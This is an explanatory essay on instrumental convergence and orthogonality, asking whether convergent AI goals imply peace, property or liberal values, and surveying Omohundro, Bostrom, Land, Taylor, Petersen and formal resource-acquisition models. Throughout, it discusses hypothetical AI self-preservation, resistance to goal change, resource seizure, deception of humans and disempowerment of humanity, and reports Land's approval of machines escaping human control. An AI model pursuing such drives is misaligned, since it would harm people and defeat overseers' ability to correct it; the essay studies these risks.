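# Do instrumentally convergent goals imply particular political or moral values?

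## What the question asks

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different aims will tend to pursue many of the same means. A person who wants to cure a disease, a party that wants to win an election and a machine built to prove theorems will all do better if they continue to exist and have resources. Writers on artificial intelligence developed the hypothesis in the late 2000s to predict what very capable machines would do. They mostly used it to warn that a machine with a harmless goal might still take what people need to live.

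The same reasoning has a more hopeful version. War destroys things that both sides could have used, and owners who expect to keep their property can plan further ahead. If nearly every capable agent has reason to want peace and secure property, capability might lead to a particular morality or politics, perhaps even to liberal institutions. These include markets with secure property and contract, individual rights, and elected government with limited powers. The opposing view is that capability serves any values equally well, so a tyrant can use wealth and influence as readily as a democrat.

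### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal, which many writers call a terminal goal, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps with another goal. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to a book that warns against building superhuman AI, gives the example of drivers who set out for many different destinations but almost all have to stop for fuel at some point. For the length of the trip, reaching the destination is the driver's final goal and getting fuel is an instrumental one. Drivers with a full tank and a short way to go are an exception, because they don't need to stop.

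An agent in this literature need not have feelings. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro called a system intelligent, whatever its internal design, if it tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). Saying that such a system "wants" fuel means that it selects actions that get it fuel.

The standard definition of convergence is the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An instrumental goal is convergent, according to Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, if attaining it would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such goals, and he described five categories of them:

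- Self-preservation. An agent that still exists next year can work for its goal next year, so even an agent that places no value on its own life has some reason to stay alive.
- Keeping its present final goals, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. A future self with different goals would work for different things. For software that can copy itself, this may matter more than the survival of any one copy.
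- Better thinking. Sounder reasoning and more information usually lead to better decisions, although an agent with a reliable adviser may have little use for knowledge of its own.
- Better technology, meaning more efficient ways to turn inputs into whatever the agent values.
- Resources. Given mature technology, an agent can turn matter and energy to almost any purpose. Even one that cared only about its home planet could use material from elsewhere to build computers and defences.

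None of the five goals is a moral or political value such as peace, liberty or respect for others' property. Part of the reason is that Bostrom was mainly considering a single machine far more intelligent than any human. Much of the dispute is about whether something like peace belongs on the list, or follows from the five goals once an agent exists alongside others.

Bostrom built on two papers by Omohundro, who had presented the argument at a conference in San Francisco in September 2007 (Omohundro, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*). The argument starts from the physical fact that everything a system does uses up space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work). Some systems waste these resources even by their own standards. Omohundro's example is someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so wastes fuel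 driving in circles. A machine that can rewrite itself has an incentive to remove every such flaw. Once it has done so, it behaves like the rational agent of economics textbooks, with a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) and a set of probabilities for what will happen. For almost any utility function, more resources make higher scores possible.

Omohundro derived four "drives" from this: efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. His better-known later paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), defines drives as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom disliked the word, pointing out that filing tax returns is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies, but nobody has a drive to do it.

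### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom paired convergence with a second claim, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. The "more or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns what is possible in principle, so it does not imply that all goals are equally likely or that engineers could easily install whichever one they chose. Philosophers dispute it on several grounds, including that a sufficiently intelligent being might discover moral truths and be moved by them.

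Together, the two theses leave an agent's ends open but narrow down its means. If orthogonality holds, we can't infer from an agent's intelligence alone that it cares about liberty. Any argument from capability to political values has to depend on the means, that is, on which actions are useful to an agent.

The division between means and ends is not strict, because an agent can have instrumental reasons to change its own final goals. Bostrom listed several situations in which an agent would do so deliberately. For example, if potential partners will not deal with an agent they cannot trust, the agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let them verify the change. An instrumental reason would then have produced something that looks a good deal like a moral value. Omohundro described a similar strategy, which he credited to Carl Shulman, in which an agent could add a taste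 for retribution to its utility function and display it as a deterrent. The same mechanism can therefore produce honesty or vengefulness, depending on which is more useful for the agent to display.

### What the founding texts left open

Omohundro's first paper on the subject leaves open whether the drives are good or bad news. In the abstract, reproduced on the same page as his 2007 talk, he concludes from one set of premises that the best of these traits could usher in "a new era of peace and prosperity" and that the worst are "characteristic of human psychopaths".

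In the talk, Omohundro said that self-preservation gives systems a reason to build a social order with something like constitutional protection for personal property. He also sketched how a weak system might make itself not worth conquering. It could scramble its store of energy so that only it held the key, and throw the key away if a stronger system took it over. The stronger system would then do better to trade. By contrast, the abstract connects the drive to acquire with "rapid physical expansion and imperialism", and in the talk he compared such systems to profit-maximising corporations. Which tendency prevails depends partly on the balance between offence and defence, which he said people were only beginning to understand.

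Omohundro's later writings point first towards cooperation and then towards conflict. In *Creating a Cooperative Future*, Omohundro (2009) argued that conflict between entities that can redesign their own bodies would be ruinously wasteful, because each would make itself as complicated as possible to exhaust its rivals' attention. This waste would give all of them an incentive to coexist. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) wrote that systems will want the resources that others hold and will take them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Nothing in the drive itself favours trade over the other four methods. He expected the net effect to be quite negative unless designers put prosocial terms into the utility function, and he also wanted laws and enforcement.

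All of this is argument by example. The energy-scrambling defence, for instance, is a sketch in a talk and is too undeveloped to support a forecast of peace. But it does show that the hopeful and frightening readings were both present from the beginning.

### Four questions inside one

The question "Do convergent goals imply liberal values?" can mean any of four things, and the answer could be yes for one and no for the others.

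1. Valuing: must an effective agent value peace, property or liberty for its own sake?
2. Compliance: will it act as the corresponding norms ask, and under what conditions?
3. Survival: will agents or societies that hold such values outlast those that do not?
4. Justification: does the usefulness of these norms give anyone a reason to value them?

Arguments in this area most often overlook the distinction between complying with a norm and valuing what it protects. Complying means acting in accordance with the norm, for whatever reason, while valuing what it protects means caring about that thing for its own sake. For example, two drivers might both pay for their fuel, one because she thinks theft is wrong and the other because he has noticed the camera. Nobody could tell them apart on an ordinary day, but their behavior would differ when the camera broke.

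Bostrom's version of the broken camera is a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. If people arranged matters so that promoting human welfare was the best way to reach that goal, the machine would promote human welfare. But if it came to expect more decimals from destroying humanity than from continued cooperation, Bostrom wrote, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Human societies already live with a milder form of the problem. Omohundro observed that laws usually keep sociopaths from causing harm, but he also cited estimates that sociopaths make up about 4% of the population and more than half of those convicted of serious crimes. Compliance that rests on incentives is worth having, but it is only as reliable as the incentives. Values and behaviour can also differ in the other direction, since someone who sincerely values peace may still fight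 a war to secure it.

Whether values survive is a separate question, because it concerns populations rather than the reasoning of any one agent. A peaceful community could live by its principles and still lose everything to a neighbour with better weapons. In a 2008 talk on morality, Omohundro described a tribe whose members work together to make good spears. It should beat a tribe that is always quarrelling, but within it, a member who takes a spear but hides when there is work to do does better than the others. Whether cooperation spreads depends on how well the group deals with such members. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, Millidge (2026) asks whether human values would survive in a world of many competing AIs.

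Whether a value is justified is a philosophical question that a forecast can't answer. If secure property helps every society that has it, that is a reason to keep it while it helps, but not yet a reason to care about anyone's rights when they become inconvenient. Secure property might serve an empire's purposes as well as a republic's. In the same talk, Omohundro made a related distinction between an outside view of morality, which explains where moral feelings came from, and an inside view, which is how those feelings look to the person who has them. He thought the outside view was important but warned that identifying with it would be a dangerous mistake. An account of why a value was useful to our ancestors may leave open whether we should hold it.

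### One agent, several, or a civilisation

The answers also depend on whether other agents can check the one pursuing these goals. Bostrom calls an agent or body so powerful that nothing else can check it a singleton. A singleton lacks most of the practical reasons for keeping the peace and respecting property, since it has no rival to appease and can take what it might otherwise have bought. It still has a few prudential reasons for restraint. Bostrom noted that a singleton unsure of its own stability might avoid technologies that would help rebels, but it would do so to protect its rule, which has little to do with anyone's rights.

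An agent among equals has to reckon with losing. The risk changes the motive as well as the odds, on the argument of Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*: an AI that is not confident of victory also has less reason to prefer conflict to cooperation. In symbols, let W be what the agent gets from winning, L what it gets from losing, C what it gets from cooperating, and p its chance of victory. Attack pays only if

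pW + (1 − p)L > C.

With illustrative values of 100 for W, 0 for L and 60 for C, the agent needs better than a 60% chance of winning. If the value of cooperation rises to 90, it needs better than a 90% chance. The formula has no term for the agent's morals. Bostrom conceded that rivalry between powerful agents complicates his list in ways that "we do not currently fully comprehend", and the hopeful reading is strongest when such rivalry exists.

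Agents of equal power may keep the peace only among themselves. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another page on If Anyone Builds It, argues that AIs could respect each other's property but not ours, just as nobody considers a farmer a thief for taking his own hen's eggs. Guive disagrees in *The case for AI property rights*. He argues that if AIs banded together to seize human property, they would undermine confidence in property generally, and each would have to wonder whether it was next. He notes that the other American states could overpower Alaska and divide about a trillion dollars of wealth, but they don't. The two sides disagree about whether a powerful agent would see weaker ones as fellow owners or as livestock, and the usefulness of property rules alone does not settle that. The law may influence it. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under present law humans and AIs are each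 likely to do best by disempowering the other, and that giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts could reduce the danger.

A civilisation made of many agents need not resemble its members. It can keep property secure even if few members care about property for its own sake, provided enough of them enforce the rules. It can go to war even if most of them want peace, and it can be liberal at home and predatory abroad. The If Anyone Builds It page makes a version of this point when it says that AIs that had agreed to divide the available resources among themselves would not welcome newcomers with whom they would have to divide them again. On the other side, *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that the literature on AI futures pays too little attention to institutions, which can steer a society towards disaster or away from it.

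Conceptual arguments and mathematical models of a single agent bear mainly on what an effective agent must value. Game theory and experiments with AI systems bear on when it will comply. Evolutionary models and the history of societies bear on which values last, and the philosophy of self-interest bears on whether something's usefulness is a reason to value it.

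## Conceptual arguments about intelligence and values

According to the orthogonality thesis, a capable agent could have almost any goal. Critics of the thesis think an agent that reasons well will come to value some things and abandon others. Some expect such an agent to end up wanting intelligence and power for their own sake. Others believe in objective moral truths and expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to discover those truths and become good.

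### Universal instrumental values

The most direct way to derive values from instrumentally convergent goals is to treat those goals as final ones. Roko Mijic, then a mathematics student, proposed this in 2008. He used the term "universal instrumental values" for the things that nearly all agents would pursue as means. His candidates resembled Omohundro's drives and included creativity. Mijic thought this morality was more objective than the usual lists of human goods, such as happiness, knowledge and health, because it did not depend on the preferences of one kind of mind.

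Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who later co-wrote the book behind the If Anyone Builds It website, replied the same year. He pointed out that no action is useful to every possible mind, since for any action one can describe a mind whose only goal is to avoid it. Mijic could settle for a large majority of minds, but then an agent that followed his rule would do odd things, such as driving around with no destination, because almost any agent finds it useful to travel.

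Valuing a means for its own sake can lead an agent to choose a worse way of reaching its goal. Suppose a driver values reaching her destination at 100 and has a 50% chance of getting there on the fuel she has. Stopping for fuel would raise the chance to 80%, so the stop is worth 30 to her. A short cut would get her there for certain without refuelling, so it is worth 50. She has time for only one of the two and should take the short cut. But if she also values a full tank for its own sake, at another 30, the stop seems worth 60 and she chooses it. She has counted the same benefit twice, which is how Yudkowsky described the mistake, and her chance of arriving is 80% instead of 100%.

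A means that raises the chance of reaching a goal from q to p is worth (p − q)V, where V is the value of the goal. If V is zero, the means is worth nothing, so being useful for every goal gives no reason to value something when there is no goal left for it to serve. People who don't yet know what matters do have reason to stay alive and gather resources while they find out, as a defender of Mijic might answer, but they already have a goal, which is to act on whatever they discover. The options they would be keeping open also include dominating other people.

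Mijic's rule also needs someone to decide what goes on the list. Yudkowsky suspected that Mijic had thought of creativity and not of driving because creativity appeals to humans. Readers of the exchange suggested a harsher candidate, destroying every agent with different aims, since that would help with most goals. One of them replied that agents usually have more productive things to do, because war against their own kind uses so many resources. If that is right, peace belongs on the list only while war requires so much, and a weapon that required few enough resources would remove it. A critic on Mijic's blog had already noticed that shared means do not make agents allies. An agent that wants as much suffering as possible and one that wants as much pleasure as possible both seek resources, but each would rather the other had none.

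The claim to objectivity is not much stronger. Once someone has fixed a way of counting minds and actions, "how many agents would do this?" has an answer that doesn't depend on who asks, but so does "how much health is there in this region?" Yudkowsky illustrated the point with an imaginary species, the Pebblesorters, who care only about arranging pebbles in heaps whose size is a prime number. They would reject a heap of 91 once they saw that 91 is 7 times 13, which is an objective reason that nobody else cares about. Mijic had likewise chosen a standard, popularity among agents, and Yudkowsky thought he had overlooked that it was a choice.

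Mijic came to agree with most of this. In the comments, he conceded that finding universality compelling is itself a preference that others can reject. He added that he did not favour building an AI on his theory.

### Nick Land's case against orthogonality

Mijic wanted people to turn means into ends. The British philosopher Nick Land, in blog posts of the 2010s, argued that this already happens in nature. Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes Land's central claim that Omohundro's drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". On this view, every final goal in nature began as an instrumental goal that grew beyond its original role. An intelligent machine's basic drives would be its real ends, and any goal its makers added would be a temporary encumbrance.

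Human psychology gives Land some support. Food, sex and status presumably became attractive because they helped our ancestors reproduce, and people now want them for their own sake. But the same history also produced friendship, chess and people who use contraception. If means can turn into ends, they can evidently turn into many different ends, including some that work against the original purpose. Learning where a goal came from also doesn't replace the goal. A mother who learns the evolutionary explanation of her love for her children does not start caring about copies of her genes instead.

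Land's other argument concerns what he calls the will to think. It starts from a familiar example in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee the killing. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he could not work out without taking it. Land considers refusal self-defeating because a better mind would be better at solving whatever problem Gandhi cares about, and because anyone who argues for placing some value above thought has to rely on thought to do so.

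Neither step is convincing. A better mind would solve Gandhi's problem better only if it still cared about that problem, and Gandhi doesn't know whether it would. He can also reason with the mind he has. If he concludes that he has a one in ten chance of waking up indifferent to violence, he can refuse the pill on that ground. He can do this while trusting his reasoning completely, because he wants something besides greater reasoning ability.

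The standard reply to Land is that the drives are only means to other goals. Bostrom's example is a paperclip maximiser, a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It will seek more intelligence for as long as that leads to more paperclips, without valuing intelligence for its own sake. Land answers that such a machine would lose to an agent that aims only at its own improvement, because that agent should improve faster than one that also has to pursue an outside goal. This is a prediction about competition, and analysing the concept of a goal cannot settle it.

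If Land is right, the winners will value self-cultivation and the growth of their own powers. He did not claim they would be kind. He accepted the label Social Darwinist and welcomed the idea of a machine that escapes human control and turns the solar system into computing machinery. Such an agent might keep the peace with its equals or respect their property when doing so served its goals, but so might a paperclip maximiser. In Land's future, as under the orthogonality thesis, peace and rights would sometimes be useful to such agents, which is the only standing they would have.

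### The obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took up Land's criticisms in 2024 and reached a more moderate conclusion. Following Yudkowsky, she separated two versions of orthogonality. The weak version is roughly Bostrom's. The strong version adds that an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no extra difficulty or complication beyond that of working out how to achieve the goal. Taylor reads the strong version as a claim about the length of computer programs:

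length(agent) ≈ length(intelligence) + length(goal) + a constant.

If some goals suit some kinds of mind better than others, this sum gives the wrong answer and the strong version fails. Taylor draws the opposite extreme from Land and calls it the diagonality thesis. It holds that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. Taylor rejects both the strong version and the diagonality thesis. Her obliqueness thesis is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without bringing all agents to the same ones.

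One argument starts from bounded rationality, the fact that real agents have limited time and computing power. Ideal decision theory requires consistent preferences, which less intelligent agents mostly lack. Omohundro gives the example of a driver who wastes fuel going in circles because of inconsistent preferences. A more intelligent agent would notice the waste and remove its cause. High intelligence is therefore hard to combine with inconsistent preferences, and strong orthogonality is false to that extent. But this argument rules out only inconsistent values, so it doesn't rule out those of a tyrant who consistently wants power over everyone.

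Taylor also argues that observing an agent's behaviour does not tell us how to separate its beliefs from its values. Suppose one person thinks the chance of rain is 20% and would lose 10 units of utility by getting wet, while another thinks the chance is 40% and would lose 5. Both expect to lose 2 units by going out without an umbrella, so both will carry one whenever the inconvenience is less than 2 units. More generally, multiplying the probability of some state of the world and dividing the stakes in that state by the same amount leaves the agent's choices unchanged. Since beliefs plainly change with intelligence, Taylor doubts that values can be wholly independent of it. She considers this one of her weaker arguments, because someone could reply that only some beliefs change with reflection and that values are like the beliefs that don't.

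Taylor answers that reply with a model called logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. Programs inside the algorithm bet on the statements, and a theorem prover settles the bets. Some statements can never be proved or disproved, and two versions of the algorithm may forever assign them different probabilities. Each version still revises these probabilities to fit the other probabilities it assigns. Taylor thinks reflection would, in much the same way, keep adjusting an intelligent agent's values without determining where they ended up.

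An agent's ontology, its inventory of what exists, can also change. Human desires for food and social acceptance are much older than physics, and some people who learn physics begin to wonder whether free will or morality is real. A goal stated in the old terms needs translating into the new ones, and Taylor knows of no satisfactory way to do it. She suggests that "paperclip" is a natural category mainly for minds of roughly human intelligence. The same could be true of political categories, and a change of ontology can unsettle liberal values as easily as tyrannical ones. If minds could copy themselves, for example, "one person, one vote" would need a new interpretation, which better physics would not supply.

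Taylor's argument from symmetries bears most directly on morality. She observes that people who think hard about ethics tend to notice that cases they had treated differently are alike in the relevant respects, and they adjust their values to match. One of her examples is the question of whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured or for an astronomical number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. She says people who have thought about this more are more likely to prefer the torture, because the alternative is hard to fit into any consistent ranking. Another example is the view that a perfect software copy of a person would also be conscious.

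These examples suggest a drift towards impartiality, but Taylor offers no survey, and people who enjoy such puzzles may have differed from everyone else before they took them up. The drift is also awkward for liberals, since a willingness to torture one person to spare many others a trivial discomfort is hard to reconcile with individual rights. And an agent can treat everyone alike by caring about nobody, as a paperclip maximiser does.

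None of the arguments establishes a particular moral or political value, and Taylor does not claim otherwise. She says that superintelligent machines need not be good. She compares the effect of intelligence on values to a current that a boat's crew must allow for when steering. Her rough intuition is that intelligence and values are only 3 degrees away from full convergence, though she admits that it is unclear what the number measures. Even a small angle would matter. The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that if mature superintelligences can end up with different values, and we would endorse only some of those values, then giving machines the right values is as important as ever.

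### The dispute of 2026

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, builds on Land and Taylor. Lumpenspace grants that intelligence does not imply human morality and that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible in principle. The post argues against "empirical orthogonality", the expectation that petty goals would survive realistic training, competition and self-modification.

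The main argument is that a petty goal puts a machine at a disadvantage. A machine that keeps maximising paperclips while its understanding of physics is transformed has to keep translating between its latest theories and a human notion of bent wire. It must also refuse any change that would make its motives more adaptable. A rival that wants only greater capability has neither constraint and should eventually win. Lumpenspace argues that a mind's goals generalise as it becomes more capable, and cites human history as evidence, in which curiosity about the next valley grew into the mapping of the cosmic microwave background.

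Many of the replies complained that lumpenspace was attacking a view nobody held. One critic said that orthogonality, even in its strong form, concerns what a designer with a deep understanding of intelligence could build from scratch. The critic said the thesis never claimed that all goals are equally likely to emerge from competition, and called that claim trivially false. This is a fair account of what Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote, but people do use the thesis more loosely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers for moving from the claim that any combination of intelligence and motivation is possible in principle to the claim that the two have almost no relationship. The LessWrong discussion also quoted an Effective Altruism Forum post that reported a poll on what the thesis implies. In the poll, 14 of 16 respondents chose the answer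 that the relationship is absent or extremely weak, though 16 volunteers are too few to show how common the misreading is.

Critics of orthogonality can also be imprecise. *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, another LessWrong post, claims to refute the thesis by arguing that some goals can't be expressed in an overly simple picture of the world, but Bostrom had already made an exception for minds too simple to hold a complicated goal.

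Lumpenspace raises a more substantial objection, that it is contradictory to imagine a mind that can conquer the world but never notices that its goal is an accident of training. The critic answered that the machine would notice and carry on regardless. Humans know that their values are an accident of evolution, and most still love their families. Lumpenspace's argument about running costs might explain why such a machine would lose to its rivals, but it gives the machine no reason to change its goal.

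Others questioned whether competition favours intelligence. Thinking uses free energy, so selection should also work against agents that think more than they need to, and ants have thrived with little thought. Defenders replied that the advantages of intelligence outweigh the energy it uses, as the position of humans relative to ants suggests. Which effect is larger presumably depends on the environment, and neither side offered a measurement.

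Lumpenspace treats a singleton, a ruler without rivals, as the hardest case, because a machine with a foolish goal might only need to win once. Lumpenspace replies that a singleton would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it could not foresee, so the pressure to become more intelligent would continue. That pressure may continue, but a paperclip maximiser could meet all those demands by treating intelligence as a means of making paperclips. The post lists observations that would count against its argument, including models that preserve their literal training goals through large changes of ontology, and agents with narrow goals that regularly beat agents built to increase their own intelligence.

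This dispute has less bearing on politics than its intensity suggests. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* makes clear that Land was not predicting convergence on liberal humanism, and in the comments lumpenspace denied arguing that peaceful coexistence was likely. If the post is right, the universe will fill with something more interesting than paperclips, but humans may be no safer.

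### Discovering moral truths

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks about them. If it is correct, there is a simple argument against orthogonality. A superintelligence would be better than people at finding every other kind of truth, including mathematical truths, which cannot be observed. It would presumably find the moral truths too and, being rational, would act on them.

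The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that people who fear a paperclip maximiser usually assume it would understand human moral philosophy better than any human, if only to deceive us, but would never use this understanding to question its own goal. He accepts that this could happen but denies that it is obvious. He also thinks that most of the academics who became Nazis were second-rate, with a few exceptions such as the physicist Werner Heisenberg. These exceptions are a problem for him, since one great physicist who served the regime is enough to show that great intelligence can coexist with bad values.

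Philosophers often approach the question through Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, and he holds no false beliefs about Tuesdays. Parfit thought this case showed that a goal can be irrational in itself. If so, covering the planet with paperclips might also be an irrational goal, which a perfectly rational machine would not have.

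Bostrom responded that the man could still be excellent at choosing means to his ends, which is all that "intelligence" means in the orthogonality thesis. This protects the thesis but leaves open whether a real machine would be likely to plan well without the wider kind of rationality. Realists doubt that it would, because an ability to reason about unfamiliar subjects should extend to ethics. But the comparison with mathematics is weaker than it looks, because someone who believes a false theorem will eventually run into a contradiction, while someone with a false moral view may never do so. There seem to be many consistent moral outlooks, and reasoning that only removes inconsistencies could lead different agents to different ones.

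A machine that found the moral truth might still not care about it. On the view associated with David Hume, a belief leads to action only together with a desire, so a machine that learned that suffering is bad would act on that fact only if it already wanted to avoid what is bad. Bostrom makes a weaker assumption, that an agent could have some other desire strong enough to override its moral knowledge. Intelligent psychopaths who can explain why cruelty is wrong but remain indifferent to it seem to be a human example.

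Realists answer that such people either do not fully understand the moral truth or are too weak-willed to follow it, and that an ideally rational agent would have neither defect. That may be right about ideal rationality, but if being ideally rational includes acting on moral truths, then ideally rational agents are good by definition. The argument does not show that engineers couldn't build a machine that plans better than any human but falls short of this ideal.

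The content of the moral truth is also uncertain. A superintelligence that discovered that people have natural rights would respect their property. If it discovered that only the total amount of happiness matters, it might replace us with beings who are easier to make happy. Some realists accept this and say that we should have no moral objection if killing us really were for the best. The argument from realism therefore leads to liberal institutions only if morality requires them.

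### Petersen's argument from learned goals

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) tries to show how a machine could be ethical without assuming that moral truths will motivate it. He takes most of his premises from Bostrom, whose warnings he wants to test. The first is that nobody can write a complicated final goal directly into a program. Even "maximise paperclips" raises questions that no programmer could answer in advance, such as whether staples count, or a clip 20 nanometres long, or one that could never hold paper because the paper and its users have all become paperclips. A machine with such a goal would have to learn what the goal is.

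Petersen proposes that a machine could learn its final goal by using coherence to tell better versions of the goal from worse ones. The machine would look for the interpretation of its goal that fits best with everything else it believes and plans, much as people do when they try to work out what they really want from life. The proposal addresses a problem that seems to make learning a final goal impossible. If the machine judges versions of the goal by a further goal, then that further goal was its real final goal all along, and if it has no standard, the change is arbitrary.

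Coherence alone does not make an agent ethical. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's point that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could aim to maximise suffering. Petersen therefore adds some beliefs about personal identity. He borrows the philosopher Sharon Street's character Hortense, who, like Parfit's man, doesn't care about future Tuesdays. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified on the day and cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concludes from this conflict between Hortense and her future self that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its own future selves.

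A program can copy itself or split in two, so the line between its future self and another agent is faint. Bostrom had suggested that the important unit might be a "teleological thread", a series of agents joined by a common goal. Petersen extends the thread back to the machine's predecessors, who include its human designers. To understand its own goal, the machine has to understand what they wanted, which was presumably useful paperclips for living customers. The designers' goals are not sharply separate from other people's either, so even a machine built by a vengeful scientist would end up considering everyone's aims. Petersen argues that working out a goal that coheres with the goals of all creatures is plausibly the same thing as ethical reasoning.

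The weakest step in the argument is from protecting one's goals to deferring to what one's designers hoped for. An agent protects its goals because it wants them achieved, and that gives it no reason to defer to earlier hopes. An adult can know exactly what her parents hoped for her and consistently choose another life. A machine that is still unsure of its goal is in a different position, but it would need a reason to consult its designers' hopes and not just the signals they used to train it.

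Much also depends on how the machine weighs conflicting goals. It could reach a coherent result by sacrificing a minority, or by giving most weight to whoever wants something most intensely. Petersen's argument comes the closest of these to a recognisable political value, because his machine would take everyone's aims into account. But that doesn't require democracy, since a planner with absolute power could do the same.

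Petersen accepts that his argument would not apply if engineers could specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and dimensions, because the machine would then have nothing to learn about its goal. He also notes that a chain of plausible claims is much less plausible than any one of them, and he puts the probability that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at roughly 30%. Six independent steps, each with an 82% chance of being right, would have about the same chance of all being right.

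## Mathematical models of a single agent

Claims about convergence usually include a phrase like "almost any goal", but conceptual arguments provide no way to count goals. Mathematical models can make the phrase precise, often by drawing an agent's goals at random and working out what most of the resulting agents would do. The models are simple enough to check whether, and at which step, anything like peace or property enters them.

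### A choice between four outcomes

Suppose an agent has to choose between two branches. The first leads to a choice among three outcomes, and the second leads to a single fourth outcome. We don't know what the agent wants, so we give each outcome a utility drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent knows these utilities and chooses the outcome with the highest one. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, and three of them lie on the first branch, so the agent takes that branch with probability 3/4. If the first branch has m outcomes and the second has n, the agent takes the first with probability m/(m + n).

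If the larger branch is labelled "keep the peace", the agent can go on to trade with its neighbour, form an alliance with it or ignore it, while the other branch is a war that leaves both in ruins. Three quarters of random agents keep the peace. If the larger branch is instead labelled "seize the neighbour's land", the agent can go on to farm the land, mine it or build on it, while the other branch leaves everything as it is. Three quarters of random agents now invade. The calculation in both cases favours whichever branch leaves more outcomes within reach, and whoever drew the diagram decided which branch that was.

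The probability of peace also depends on how we count outcomes. If we distinguish three ways of living among the ruins and let the agent choose among them, each branch has three outcomes and the probability falls to 1/2. It also falls to 1/2 if the three peaceful outcomes are so alike that the agent values them equally, because they then count as one outcome.

### Taking from places the agent does not value

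Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built one of the earliest formal models of an agent that gathers resources. They divide the universe into regions, each of which is in some state. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region and decides which of its resources to use there. Actions can consume resources or produce them, and technology counts as a resource along with matter and energy. The agent's utility is a sum over the final states of the regions:

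U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

If Uᵢ has the same value whatever happens in region i, the agent is indifferent to that region. A plan for a region is a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it uses and produces more. Solar panels are an example, since they take energy to make and later return it.

They prove three theorems about such plans. The first shows that if a cheap lunch is available in a region the agent is indifferent to, and requires only resources that would otherwise go unused, then at least one of the agent's best strategies extracts resources from that region. This result is weak because an equally good strategy might leave the region alone. The second theorem shows that if the extra resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere, every best strategy extracts resources from the region.

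The third theorem covers an agent that does care about the region. If extracting resources would add more to the agent's utility elsewhere than the largest difference the region's state can make, every best strategy still extracts resources. Suppose a flourishing forest is worth 10 more units of utility to the agent than a dead one. If the timber would add 12 units to its projects elsewhere, the agent will take timber. If the timber would add only 8, the theorem does not determine what the agent does.

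Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world in which each region is a row of m binary digits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, but gives more weight to 1s in some regions than in others. It can permanently destroy a digit to release one unit of energy, or use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Humans live in one of the regions, h. If the agent gives h no weight and there are at least m zeros elsewhere, it destroys every digit in h, or all but one. If it gives h some weight, it destroys the 0s there or turns them into 1s, leaving at most one 0.

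The second case, in which the agent cares a great deal about region h, matters more for politics. The agent fills h with what the agent values, and the model has no term for what the inhabitants want. Giving the region more weight makes the agent attend to it more, but doesn't make the agent more willing to leave the inhabitants alone.

The paper was partly a reply to the AI researchers Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall, who had argued that trade and cooperation are convergent goals too. In the model, the agent trades as long as trade brings in more than force would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that trade may well be easier than force for a machine that is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. They are less persuaded that a machine would ignore us because space holds so much more energy. It could take both, so its decision would depend on whether stripping the Earth yielded more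 than it used. By their figures, a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million more in plants and other living matter.

*Instrumental convergence*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, makes a similar point about property. Buying a $20,000 plane ticket is a better way to reach San Francisco than staying at home, but nobody should buy it if another airline charges $400. Likewise, an initially unopposed paperclip maximiser might get more paperclips by obeying property law than by doing nothing. But if it could get 10⁵⁵ paperclips by ignoring the law, and only fewer by obeying it, then obeying is not a convergent strategy for it.

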